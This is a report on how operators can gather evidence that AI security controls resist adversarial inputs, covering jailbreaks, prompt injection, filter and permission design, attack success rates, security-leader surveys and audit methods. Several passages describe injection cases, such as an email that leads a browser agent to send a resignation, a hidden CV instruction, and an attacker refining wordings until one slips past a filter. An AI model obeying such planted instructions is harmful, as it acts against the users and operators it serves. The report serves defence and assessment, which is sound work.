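# Testing evidence for AI security controls against adversarial inputs

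## Adversarial inputs and the controls meant to stop them

An adversarial input is text, an image or other data crafted to make an AI system do what its operator or user does not want. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system, whether it built the underlying model or bought it. Examples include a retailer with a customer chatbot and a law firm whose software assistant sorts the post. Controls are measures that operators use to prevent, detect or limit the harm from adversarial inputs, such as a filter on incoming text or a rule that a person must approve each payment. An operator can easily show that a control exists, but needs evidence from tests to show that it works. Attackers complicate these tests because they can rewrite their inputs once they find out what the control blocks.

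Adversarial inputs were a problem before chatbots and still are. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and effective methods for attacking neural networks to 2013. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, in four different ways within ten days.

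### Kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) put it in the wrong category. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and have put black and white stickers on road signs to make a sign detector fail. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In an older case that NIST recounts, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring the images. Many of the filters that guard language models are also classifiers, so these attacks matter to operators of language models too.

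A jailbreak is an adversarial input that a user gives a model to make it produce output its developer forbids. For example, a user might get a children's chatbot trained never to swear to do so by asking for a pirate's lines in a play. NIST gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a cleverly framed request puts these aims in conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of text than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model may be able to process a request in a rare language or an odd encoding that its refusal training didn't cover.

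In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in what a model reads to make the model serve the attacker. A customer attempts a direct injection by telling a shop's chatbot to write a limerick and ignore the shop's instruction to discuss only its goods. An indirect injection arrives in outside data, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker doesn't need to use the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the model to approve it for interview.

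Sources define "prompt injection" differently, which can mislead a buyer. NIST's definition covers both direct and indirect injection, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for cases where a third party misleads the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish a jailbreak, which defeats the intentions of the model's designer, from a prompt injection, which defeats those of the user. A vendor who claims resistance to "prompt injection" may therefore have tested only for hostile documents and have no results for attacks by customers.

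### Why language models are exposed

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. This sequence combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the system has fetched. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identifies this combination of trusted instructions and untrusted data as the weakness that attackers exploit when they hijack an agent.

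NIST likens the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes the text from a web form straight into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the form and get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the command first and passes the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

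David C accepts the resemblance but calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same fix to work. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between a command and a value. Detection, special training and labels for untrusted text all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model stays confusable, so operators can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. On this argument, a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The NCSC objection is compatible with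 NIST's comparison, which concerns where the flaw comes from rather than whether anyone can remove it.

OpenAI takes much the same view, although it sells agents and has commercial reasons to claim more. Its post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its Atlas browser, concedes that "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging" and that nobody is likely ever to solve the problem fully. A deterministic guarantee holds for every possible input, as the parameterised query's does. The post also describes an injection that OpenAI's own automated attacker discovered. The attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Teaching slides from UT Austin cite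 EchoLeak, a case in which one email made Microsoft Copilot, a widely sold product, send out files.

OpenAI's concession concerns the model, and the ordinary software around it can still give guarantees. For example, a mail server can refuse every message to an outside address, however thoroughly an attacker has manipulated the model that wrote it. But a reviewer cannot read through a model, as they could a website's database queries, and conclude that planted instructions will fail. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that triggers it. Operators therefore have little evidence besides tests for controls that depend on how a model behaves.

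### What the controls do

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt. A developer can mark text as trusted or untrusted and tell the model which to follow, or can repeat the user's request at the end, after the untrusted text. Either measure should make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but neither guarantees that it won't.

Training against attacks is meant to build the same resistance into the model itself. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model as an attacker, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker proposes an injection, runs it against a simulation of the browser agent, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection several times before committing to it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. This approach assumes, as Nasr and colleagues explain, that resistance to a diverse set of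 known attacks will carry over to unknown ones. That assumption calls for caution, because the same researchers broke 12 published defences, several of this type, with stronger attacks than the original tests had used.

Filters sit outside the model. An input filter classifies text before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply or the proposed action. The crudest filter, a list of forbidden phrases, fails because an attacker can rephrase without end, as David C points out. Filters that are themselves language models cope better with rephrasing, but NIST warns that their failures may correlate with those of the model they guard, so that one text defeats both. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on office staff. To recognise one, a filter must detect a lie, often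 without the context that would expose it, and OpenAI says such filters do not usually catch these fully developed attacks.

Permission limits are designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and they restrict what the system can do afterwards. OpenAI uses two terms from software security: an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. Permission limits remove or restrict the sink. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes mislead the clerk, and a separate system caps the amount. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges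 should drop to that party's. A model that reads strangers' emails would then have only the tools that the operator would give a stranger. The rule is simple, but it makes an email assistant less useful, because people want it to act on the emails it receives.

The NCSC has given similar advice on agents. Its summary of a joint report with its Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and US counterparts recommends that organisations give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the centre urged sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), oversight and tight access controls.

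Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action the model proposes before it takes effect. Atlas's designers built the agent to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. ChatGPT has a related mechanism that is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transfer. Confirmation helps only if the person reads the request and can tell a bad one from a good one, and frequent requests get people used to clicking yes.

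Monitoring comes later still. The operator logs the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and looks for departures from normal activity. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Someone has to examine the logs for this to work.

### Attack success rate, false positives and the attacker's access

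The usual measure of a control against attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated way of counting. The way of counting can change the rate substantially. CAISI tested five malicious tasks on an agent that used a model from October 2024, now long out of date. The average success rate was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once and 80% when it tried each attack 25 times, with no change in the agent or the attacks. The average also does not reflect how much harm a successful attack would do, since one task was to send a stranger a harmless email and another was to steal files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The success rate also depends on circumstances that the attacker does not control. OpenAI describes an injection from 2025 that worked on ChatGPT in half of its trials, all of which used one particular user request.

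A low attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that a control wrongly blocks. A filter that rejects every email has an attack success rate of zero. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 10,000 emails contain injections, and a filter catches 9 of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate emails. It blocks about 109 emails, of which about 100 are legitimate. Staff who release blocked emails will learn that nearly all of them are legitimate, and may well release attacks too. NIST recommends that evaluators measure a defence's robustness together with the other properties it affects, such as accuracy, because improving one often worsens another.

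Results also depend on what the tester allowed the attacker to know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With full knowledge (white-box access), the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to an input would alter the result.
- With scores only, the attacker can submit inputs and receives the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, which show whether a change brought the attack closer.
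- With outputs only, the attacker receives the final text or label and must infer the rest.

Most outsiders who attack a hosted commercial model can see only its outputs. This restriction gives limited protection because attacks often transfer between models. NIST describes how an attacker can develop an input on an openly available model, with full knowledge of it, and then use it against a closed one. An attacker may also know about the model without knowing about the control, or the reverse. A threat model records these assumptions by stating who attacks, what they want, what they know and how much they can spend. An attack success rate reported without a threat model is little help in judging a particular operator's risk.

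### An email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a language model bought from a vendor. The assistant reads and summarises incoming mail, searches the employee's mailbox and files, and drafts and sends replies. The company has installed three controls. An injection filter classifies each incoming message before the model receives it and quarantines any it flags. A limit on outside addresses, written as ordinary code in the mail server, rejects anything the assistant tries to send outside the company unless the recipient is on an approved list. If the recipient is on that list, a confirmation step shows the employee the address, the text and any attachments, and the employee must approve the message before it is sent.

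The attacker in this threat model is an outsider with modest capabilities who wants a confidential contract. They know one employee's email address and can send as many emails as they like. They can't see the model's scores or directly learn how the filter classified an email, but they could buy the same assistant and practise on their own copy.

To get the contract by email, this attacker needs a message that passes the filter and gets the model to attach the file to a reply. The reply must go to an address on the approved list whose mailbox the attacker can read, perhaps that of a supplier whose password was stolen, and the employee must approve it. The three controls fail for different reasons. The filter fails when a message is worded well enough, the recipient limit fails when the code has a gap or the list is too broad, and the confirmation step fails when the employee is in a hurry.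 Other attacks face fewer controls. An email that gets the assistant to misreport a supplier's new bank details in a summary only has to pass the filter, because the assistant sends nothing and there is nothing to confirm.

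## How confident organisations are, and how many have tested

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that heads of security usually have a policy and some controls for AI. They also suggest that many doubt those controls and a minority have tested them with attacks. Some are confident without having tested much. Auditors treat whether a control exists and whether it works as separate matters, and most of the survey questions cover only whether it exists.

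### Trust in the controls

Proofpoint (2026), which sells email and data security products, surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026. Of these, 63% said their organisation had AI security controls, and 52% were not fully confident that the controls would detect a compromised AI. The share who were not fully confident was 42% in the UK and 60% in Australia. This group includes everyone from the slightly doubtful to those with no trust at all.

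Proofpoint also reports that half of the organisations with controls had a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident, and presents this as a sign that confidence exceeds effectiveness. The figure is poor evidence about whether the controls work. Across all organisations, 42% reported an incident, so if both figures cover the same respondents, only about 28% of those without controls did. Controls are unlikely to cause incidents, but organisations that have them probably use more AI or detect more of their incidents, and some will have bought the controls after an incident.

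In a survey by NetFoundry, a network security company, only 15% of respondents were very confident that existing tools could adequately protect AI deployments. Chief information security officers (CISOs) were less confident than the other respondents. The article reporting the survey, Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits*, gives no sample size.

The lowest confidence figure comes from Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), for which a research firm surveyed 300 executives at US companies with 3,000 or more employees in December 2025. Pentera calls them all CISOs, although only about a fifth held that post. Asked what they would tell their chief executive about defending their AI systems, 1% chose "very confident", 78% "somewhat confident" and 21% "not very confident". The wording probably reduced the share who chose "very confident",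 because that answer continued "we're well-prepared and tested". An executive who was very confident but had run no tests had no accurate option, since the "somewhat confident" answer included an admission of gaps.

Three quarters of Pentera's respondents said they protected AI with existing tools for devices, cloud services, applications or programming interfaces, and 11% said they had tools made for AI. They could choose several answers, and a third said they had no technical controls for AI. At least 8% must therefore have chosen both existing tools and no controls, so some people answered carelessly or read the options differently. Zeltser and Sounil Yu's 2026 survey of over 300 security professionals is better evidence for the same pattern, and its questions and data are public. Their respondents relied most often on general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often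 on products specific to AI security.

The older tools, which Pentera labels "legacy controls", are not necessarily weak. The email assistant's limit on outside addresses is ordinary mail-server code and may be the best of its three controls. Older tools are less suited to judging whether an email contains planted instructions. Zeltser and Yu found that the prompts, retrieved content and memory an agent works from, where adversarial inputs arrive, were among the assets least likely to have a dedicated control and among those respondents most often named as a worry.

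### How many have tested

IANS, a research and advisory firm for security chiefs, comes closest to asking about attacks. Its *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of organisations have a dedicated AI policy, 29% have tested their AI security, and 71% have not tested their AI systems at all. Lagonsin (2026) specifies in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* that the 29% refers to adversarial testing.

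IANS says its data from the first half of 2026 came from 113 CISOs, but Lagonsin traces the 29% figure to an earlier benchmark study, which may have used a different sample. For a random sample of 113, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

Other organisations asked broader or narrower questions. SandboxAQ, which sells security software, surveyed senior security leaders in regulated industries, and Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* reports its results on assessments. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* covers checks before deployment. Its sample was 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, asked whether organisations could shut an AI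 system down, and discusses the answers in *The AI Security Gap*.

| Source | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | CISOs, first half of 2026 | Adversarial testing of AI | 29% |
| SandboxAQ, in Help Net Security | 102 security leaders, US and EU, April 2025 | A full security assessment specific to AI | 28% |
| Pentera | 300 US executives, December 2025 | Penetration tests that include AI systems | 52% |
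| Pentera | The same 300 | Prompt injection or model manipulation among the scenarios tested | About 68% |
| World Economic Forum | 804 people, published January 2026 | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals, 2026 | A documented shutdown process, tested regularly | 12% |

The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organisations have a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. 40% review their tools periodically and 24% assess them once. These figures can include companies that send each vendor a questionnaire but never test the product by attacking it.

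Pentera's two figures are hard to reconcile because more respondents said they tested prompt injection than said they directed penetration testers (people hired to break in with permission) at AI systems. Some companies may run injection tests in a separate programme, or the executives may have counted tests they had only planned. Only 4% said they had added no AI-related scenario to their testing, but one of the scenarios they could select was phishing written by AI, which tests staff, not the company's own AI systems.

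Pentera's 52% and IANS's 29% also differ by more than chance would easily explain. Pentera sampled only large companies, which can better afford tests, and it sells automated security testing. IANS asked the more relevant question but had a smaller sample. Read cautiously, the surveys suggest that roughly a quarter to a half of larger organisations have attacked their own AI systems in some way. A company could answer yes if its staff had once tried ten well-known jailbreaks, and the figures don't show how hard the testers tried, whether they revised their attacks after a failure, or what they found.

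ISACA's question is the most precise of the set because it covers a single control, the process for shutting down an AI system, and whether anyone tests it regularly. A shutdown process limits the damage from an attack that the other controls missed. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had such a process, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. Among the 681 European respondents, 21% said their organisation could halt one within half an hour, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*.

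### Confidence without tests

In SandboxAQ's *The AI Security Confidence Gap* (2025), 77% of security leaders felt confident about defending against AI threats. Only 28% of the organisations surveyed had carried out a full assessment of their AI security, so at least 49% of the sample was confident without one.

There are two reasons to discount that contrast somewhat. "AI threats" may include attacks that criminals carry out with AI against ordinary systems, which an assessment of the company's own AI wouldn't address, and some of the confident leaders may have had a partial assessment. The gap between SandboxAQ's 77% and Pentera's 1% also depends partly on which answers each company counted, so a sponsor can present similar answers as overconfidence or as alarm. Pentera's "very" and "somewhat" confident answers together come to 79%, almost the same as SandboxAQ's figure eight months earlier.

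Confidence also varies by rank. Heimdal, another security vendor, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US, according to its paid press release in TechRound (2026). In the US, 29% of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. In the UK, the shares were 18% and 11%. The published figures don't compare executives with their own staff, so they don't establish the divide within organisations that Heimdal describes.

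Practitioners may be less confident because they see failures that never reach the board. Or executives might know of protections, such as contracts or insurance, that their staff do not. Heimdal did not compare either group's answers with test results, so the gap does not show which group is right. "AI risk" also covers much more than adversarial inputs, and for many respondents it will mean colleagues pasting confidential files into a chatbot.

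Some evidence suggests that people who know more trust their controls less. SandboxAQ found that technology companies were less confident than companies in other industries, and that European organisations were less confident than US ones even though the European organisations scored higher on security maturity. In Heimdal's UK sample, data leakage was a top concern for 56% of teams with full visibility of their AI use, against 27% of teams with none. But teams may have sought visibility because they were already worried about leakage.

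Other results point the opposite way. Lagonsin reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8. Pentera found that 80% of companies with quarterly penetration tests were somewhat or very confident about AI security, compared with 71% of those with annual tests. Both sets of findings can be true, because organisations lose confidence when they find a weakness and regain some when they repair it.

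Pentera concludes that regular testing reinforces confidence, but its comparison can't establish this, because the tests covered the companies' IT in general and companies that test quarterly may differ in many other ways. Testing should raise confidence only when the control performs well. IANS also asked CISOs about the coming 24 months. Optimists were more likely than pessimists to have senior leaders who understood AI risk (80% against 48%), control of the AI security budget (81% against 50%) and a fully staffed team (41% against 9%). These conditions may well help an organisation test its controls, but they do not show that a control has withstood an attack.

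### Why confidence is weak

The surveys give the strongest evidence for a lack of skills. When Pentera asked for the two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% of respondents chose a lack of internal expertise and only 17% chose a limited budget. In Proofpoint's survey, 47% reported gaps in training, and just 10% of the organisations in SandboxAQ's survey had a dedicated AI security team. None of these questions was specifically about people who can test AI, so a shortage of skilled testers is an inference, though only a small step from the data. AI testers have to write and revise attacks in ordinary language and judge whether the model's reply did any harm, which is different work from probing a website.

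Poor visibility is nearly as well documented. Of Pentera's respondents, 48% named it as a barrier and none claimed to know of every AI system in use. Proofpoint found that 42% of organisations had gaps in their visibility of AI or agent activity, and more than a third of NetFoundry's respondents struggled to monitor what AI agents do. An operator can't test a system it doesn't know about, and without logs it may not be able to tell whether a test attack succeeded.

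Unclear ownership probably adds to both problems, because each team can easily assume that another has arranged the tests. Zeltser and Yu found that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents described shared accountability with no primary owner, and the same share said their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

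Surveys only partly document the lack of an agreed pass mark. In Pentera's survey, 30% said that methods for testing AI security remained unclear. In a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, more than half said there were no formal audit frameworks to support their work on AI governance. Neither organisation reports whether respondents knew what attack success rate they could accept. This uncertainty may weaken confidence, but this is an inference from the nature of the flaw. Programmers can remove an SQL injection flaw, but the operator of a language model has to expect some attacks to work and decide how many are too many, given the harm each could do.

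Reliance on suppliers could plausibly make organisations doubt their AI controls, though none of the surveys measured this directly. The company with the email assistant can't inspect the model it bought, and if the vendor updates the model, last month's test results are for a version the company no longer runs. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, review the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. These figures don't show that businesses doubt their AI controls because they haven't reviewed their suppliers.

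Variation between runs is another inferred cause. A model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed later, as CAISI found when it repeated its attacks. A security team used to flaws that either exist or don't may reasonably hesitate to trust a control that has blocked an attack only once. No survey here asked whether teams hesitate for that reason.

### How much weight the surveys bear

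Proofpoint, NetFoundry, Pentera, SandboxAQ and Heimdal sell security products, and each reports a gap that its products could help fill. TechInformed makes this point about Proofpoint and adds that Proofpoint's sample leaned towards senior leaders at larger enterprises, which may be ahead of the wider market in adopting AI. Steve Martano of IANS told Lagonsin that most data on AI risk comes from vendors and reflects the supply side. IANS sells advice to CISOs, so it also has a commercial interest, though a less direct one. These interests influence which questions a company asks and which results it puts in the headline, but they don't make the answers false.

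The UK government survey, which Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025, has the strongest sample and is representative of UK organisations. Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had cyber security practices to manage its risks. Proofpoint's figure of 63% with AI security controls is much higher, but the UK average includes many very small firms. The government figure is a better guide to ordinary businesses and Proofpoint's to large ones, but neither measures how many have tested their controls.

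SANS and ISACA have less to gain from selling a particular control, although 14 technology companies sponsored the SANS survey and both organisations offer training in AI security. The SANS survey found that 61% of practitioners use AI in red team work, in which a group is assigned to break a system to find its weaknesses. This figure counts people who use AI as a tool to attack systems of any kind, and does not measure how many attack AI systems.

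Only Pentera's question about prompt injection and model manipulation covers adversarial inputs alone. The other questions mix them with stolen credentials, leaked data, unapproved chatbots and attacks that criminals write with AI. None of the surveys shows how many operators know a particular filter's failure rate against a determined attacker.

### Whether low confidence is the right response

An untested control may work, but the operator can judge it only by the record of similar controls. That record is poor for controls that depend on a model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke 12 such defences. Shadow AI Watch's unofficial summary of a 2026 report by the security firm CyberCX describes seven recurring kinds of weakness that the firm's testers found in deployed AI systems. One is that applications often rely on the model to check what a user is authorised to do. Low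 confidence in the email assistant's untested injection filter is therefore reasonable.

There is less reason to distrust the limit on outside addresses, because an engineer can read the code, check the approved list and try to send a message to an address that isn't on it. Pentera asked executives for one level of confidence in defending their whole "AI ecosystem", so their answers don't distinguish between these controls. An executive could answer "somewhat confident" whether the company has a sound recipient limit and a useless filter or the reverse, though the risks differ.

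Low confidence can be as poorly founded as high confidence. The 93% of Heimdal's US practitioners who did not say that AI risk was under control may be right, but without test results they, like the executives, are relying on impressions. Doubt also protects people only if it changes what the operator allows the system to do. In Proofpoint's survey, 87% of organisations had deployed AI assistants beyond the pilot stage, which means many doubters had deployed them anyway.

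The company with the email assistant could act on its doubt by setting the assistant's permissions as if the filter did not exist. It might stop the assistant from attaching files until someone has tested the filter, and require staff to phone a supplier before acting on new bank details in a summary.

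## Having a control and having tested it

When a company says that it has a filter against planted instructions, it may be making any of five claims:

- The company's policy requires the filter.
- Someone has installed it.
- It is active on every path that an input can take to the model.
- It would stop the attacks that the company bought it to stop.
- It goes on stopping them as the system and the attackers change.

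Each claim can be true while the next is false, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the next. Any of these claims could be false for the email assistant's filter.

### Five claims about one filter

A company's AI policy can require software to scan all incoming email for planted instructions before the assistant reads it, for months, while no such software exists. The IT department may believe that the assistant comes with a filter, when the vendor sells it as an extra. An auditor who reads only the policy won't find this out. By IANS's figures, more than twice as many organisations had an AI policy as had tested their AI security. ISACA draws a similar distinction for emergency shutdowns, where a written procedure is of little use in an incident unless staff know who may halt the system, under what conditions and how quickly.

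After the company buys and installs the filter, much of what the model reads may still go unfiltered. The default setting may log suspicious messages without quarantining them. The filter may classify the body of an email and skip the attachments. The assistant also searches the employee's mailbox and files, so a planted instruction can reach the model from a supplier's document in a shared folder or from an email that predates the filter. An administrator may have set the mail server to deliver any message the filter takes too long to classify. The company can check for such gaps by listing every source the model reads, putting a harmless text that the filter should flag in each one, and checking whether it does. This test requires no skill in attacking AI systems, but it doesn't show how hard the filter is to fool.

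A filter that covers every path may still miss the attacks that matter. If its vendor trained it on crude injections that openly order the model to ignore its instructions, it will flag those wherever they appear. A capable attacker would write something closer to a routine request from a supplier's accounts department, and OpenAI concedes that such filters do not usually catch messages of that kind.

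If skilled testers attack the filter in March and mostly fail, that result may no longer hold by September. After staff complained about quarantined invoices, an administrator may have lowered the filter's sensitivity or exempted the largest suppliers. The vendor may have replaced the model inside the filter. The assistant may have gained access to calendars, which nobody scans. Even if none of this has happened, attackers may have found and shared a wording that gets past the filter, which would then stop fewer attacks than it did in March.

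The claims don't have to become true in this order. An engineer might install a good filter that no policy mentions, and it would work until the engineer left and someone cancelled the subscription. But coverage limits the value of every later claim. If a filter scans only email, it can catch 99 of every 100 injections sent that way and still miss all those in shared documents, and an attacker who knows this will use a shared document.

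### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors have long used two terms to describe whether a control works. Design effectiveness is whether the control would stop the attacks it is meant to stop if it worked as specified. Operating effectiveness is whether it does work as specified in the live system over a period of time. A control can be weak in either respect without being weak in the other. For example, if two managers must sign every payment above £10,000, the design is weak if a dishonest clerk can split one large payment into several small ones, and the operation is weak if managers stop countersigning in December because they are busy.

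Technology buyers mostly meet this distinction in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant evaluates a service company's controls using criteria from AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Those criteria, the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), cover both the design and the operating effectiveness of controls. As the audit firm I.S. Partners explains, a Type 1 audit covers the design of the controls as of a specific date, and a Type 2 audit adds their operating effectiveness throughout a specified period. When a report covers operating effectiveness, the accountant also describes the tests performed and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

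The company with the email assistant should therefore ask its vendor which type of report it has, and then read the description of the tests. It will have to request the report, because vendors can share SOC 2 reports with customers and other stakeholders but wider use is restricted (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). arc42's *SOC 2* adds that the outcome is an examination report, not a certificate, so a buyer learns less from a "SOC 2 certified" badge on a website than from the report. The criteria date from 2017, with points of focus revised in 2022, and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy in systems of any kind. A vendor could obtain a good Type 2 report that does not mention the injection filter, or one in which the accountant tested the filter only by confirming that it was running on a sample of days.

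The auditors' distinction is harder to apply to a filter than to a payment rule. An accountant can judge the design of the two-signature rule largely by reading it and thinking of ways round it, and an engineer can judge the assistant's limit on outside addresses in much the same way. Nobody can judge a classifier this way, because a specification that reads "detects planted instructions" only restates the aim. Judging the design of a control that depends on a model's behaviour requires an experiment, so a step that is often cheap in an ordinary audit becomes expensive. A Type 1 opinion based on the vendor's description of its filter is weak evidence that the filter would stop an attack.

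A filter can lose its design effectiveness while keeping its operating effectiveness, because attackers can learn to word their messages differently while the filter still runs as specified. A payment rule that was well designed in January, by contrast, is probably still well designed in June. An auditor who accepted a filter's design in January and checked only its operation afterwards would miss that the design was no longer effective.

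### Examining, interviewing and testing

The US government's approach to assessing controls puts more weight on results. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For the email assistant, correct implementation covers installation and the paths to the model, and intended operation covers what the filter does in daily use. The desired outcome is that confidential files stay inside the company. A filter can run exactly as its vendor intended while an attacker obtains the contract, and under NIST's wording, an assessor would have to count that as a failure.

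NIST publishes its procedures for assessing controls in Special Publication 800-53A, whose fifth revision it released in January 2022. The procedures are meant to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired security and privacy outcomes (NIST, 2022). *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the publication, lists three methods (examine, interview and test), which assessors apply to documents, technical safeguards, activities such as monitoring network traffic, and the people involved.

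An assessor would examine the email filter by reading the policy, the filter's settings and a diagram of the sources that feed the model. In an interview, the assessor might ask the administrator what happens when the filter crashes, or when a director demands the release of a quarantined message. The answers can reveal exceptions that nobody wrote down. The assessor tests the filter by putting messages through it and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination can establish that the policy and the software exist, and together with interviews it will find many of the gaps in coverage, but only a test can show whether the filter stops attacks.

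The word "test" still covers a wide range of effort. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5* gives each method attributes of depth and coverage, which describe how rigorous the work is and how much of the system it takes in. An assessor who sends five well-known injections to one mailbox and another who spends two weeks attacking the assistant by every path could both report that they had tested the filter. The publication also covers controls with no active opponent, such as backups, for which a test may only mean restoring a file. A buyer who learns that an assessor "tested" a filter under SP 800-53A still needs to ask whether the test included attacks.

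### Why sampling records is not enough

Auditors often test operating effectiveness by sampling records, which works well for something like a password rule. Suppose a company requires long passwords and an auditor checks the settings of 25 randomly chosen accounts. If one account in ten broke the rule, the sample would include no violations only about 7% of the time. The method works because a violation is visible in the account's settings and because nobody arranges the accounts to avoid the sample.

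Suppose the auditor reads a sample of 60 messages that the email filter let through last quarter and finds no planted instructions. If 5% of the delivered messages had contained one, the sample would have included at least one about 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure that injections were rare among the delivered messages. But they would also have been rare if the filter were useless and hardly anyone had attacked the company, so the sample can't show whether the filter works.

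Past messages are also a poor guide to what an attacker will send. If the filter misses one in every hundred wordings of a particular request, it fails 1% of the time against wordings drawn at random. But an attacker who has bought the same assistant can try wordings on that copy until one passes, which would take about a hundred tries on average, and then send only that one. The filter may fail every time against this attacker. Its average failure rate over all possible inputs doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker chooses an input that has already worked.

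The records may also fail to reveal missed attacks. The filter's log identifies the messages it flagged but records a missed injection as an ordinary delivered email. An auditor who reads that email may not recognise the injection either, because the attacker wrote it to look like business correspondence. Similarly, a sample of 50 outgoing messages may show that an employee clicked "approve" on every one, which proves that the confirmation step ran but not that anyone read the attachments.

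Ordinary controls face opponents too, such as fraudsters who choose which invoices to forge and thieves who choose which passwords to guess. An auditor can use the length and randomness of passwords to estimate how hard they are to guess, so compliance with the password rule is a reasonable stand-in for protection. The filter's log gives no comparable estimate of how well the filter would resist a new attack. The filter's situation is closer to that of fraud controls, where an auditor who checked only a random sample of invoices could easily miss a careful forger.

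Records are still the best evidence of whether the filter ran every day on every mailbox, who changed its sensitivity, and how quickly staff reviewed quarantined messages. Testers who attack the assistant for two weeks can't establish any of this for the rest of the year. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published a specification that it describes as a framework for collecting evidence continuously and reporting it automatically, so that assessments keep up with AI systems that change. For an injection filter, continuous records would show a lowered setting within hours, but they would not show that a new wording defeats the filter unless someone kept sending fresh attacks.

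### What laws and standards require

Laws and standards for AI differ in whose systems they cover and in whether they require a control, a test or an independent test. Most of the legal duties fall on companies that develop AI, not those that buy it.

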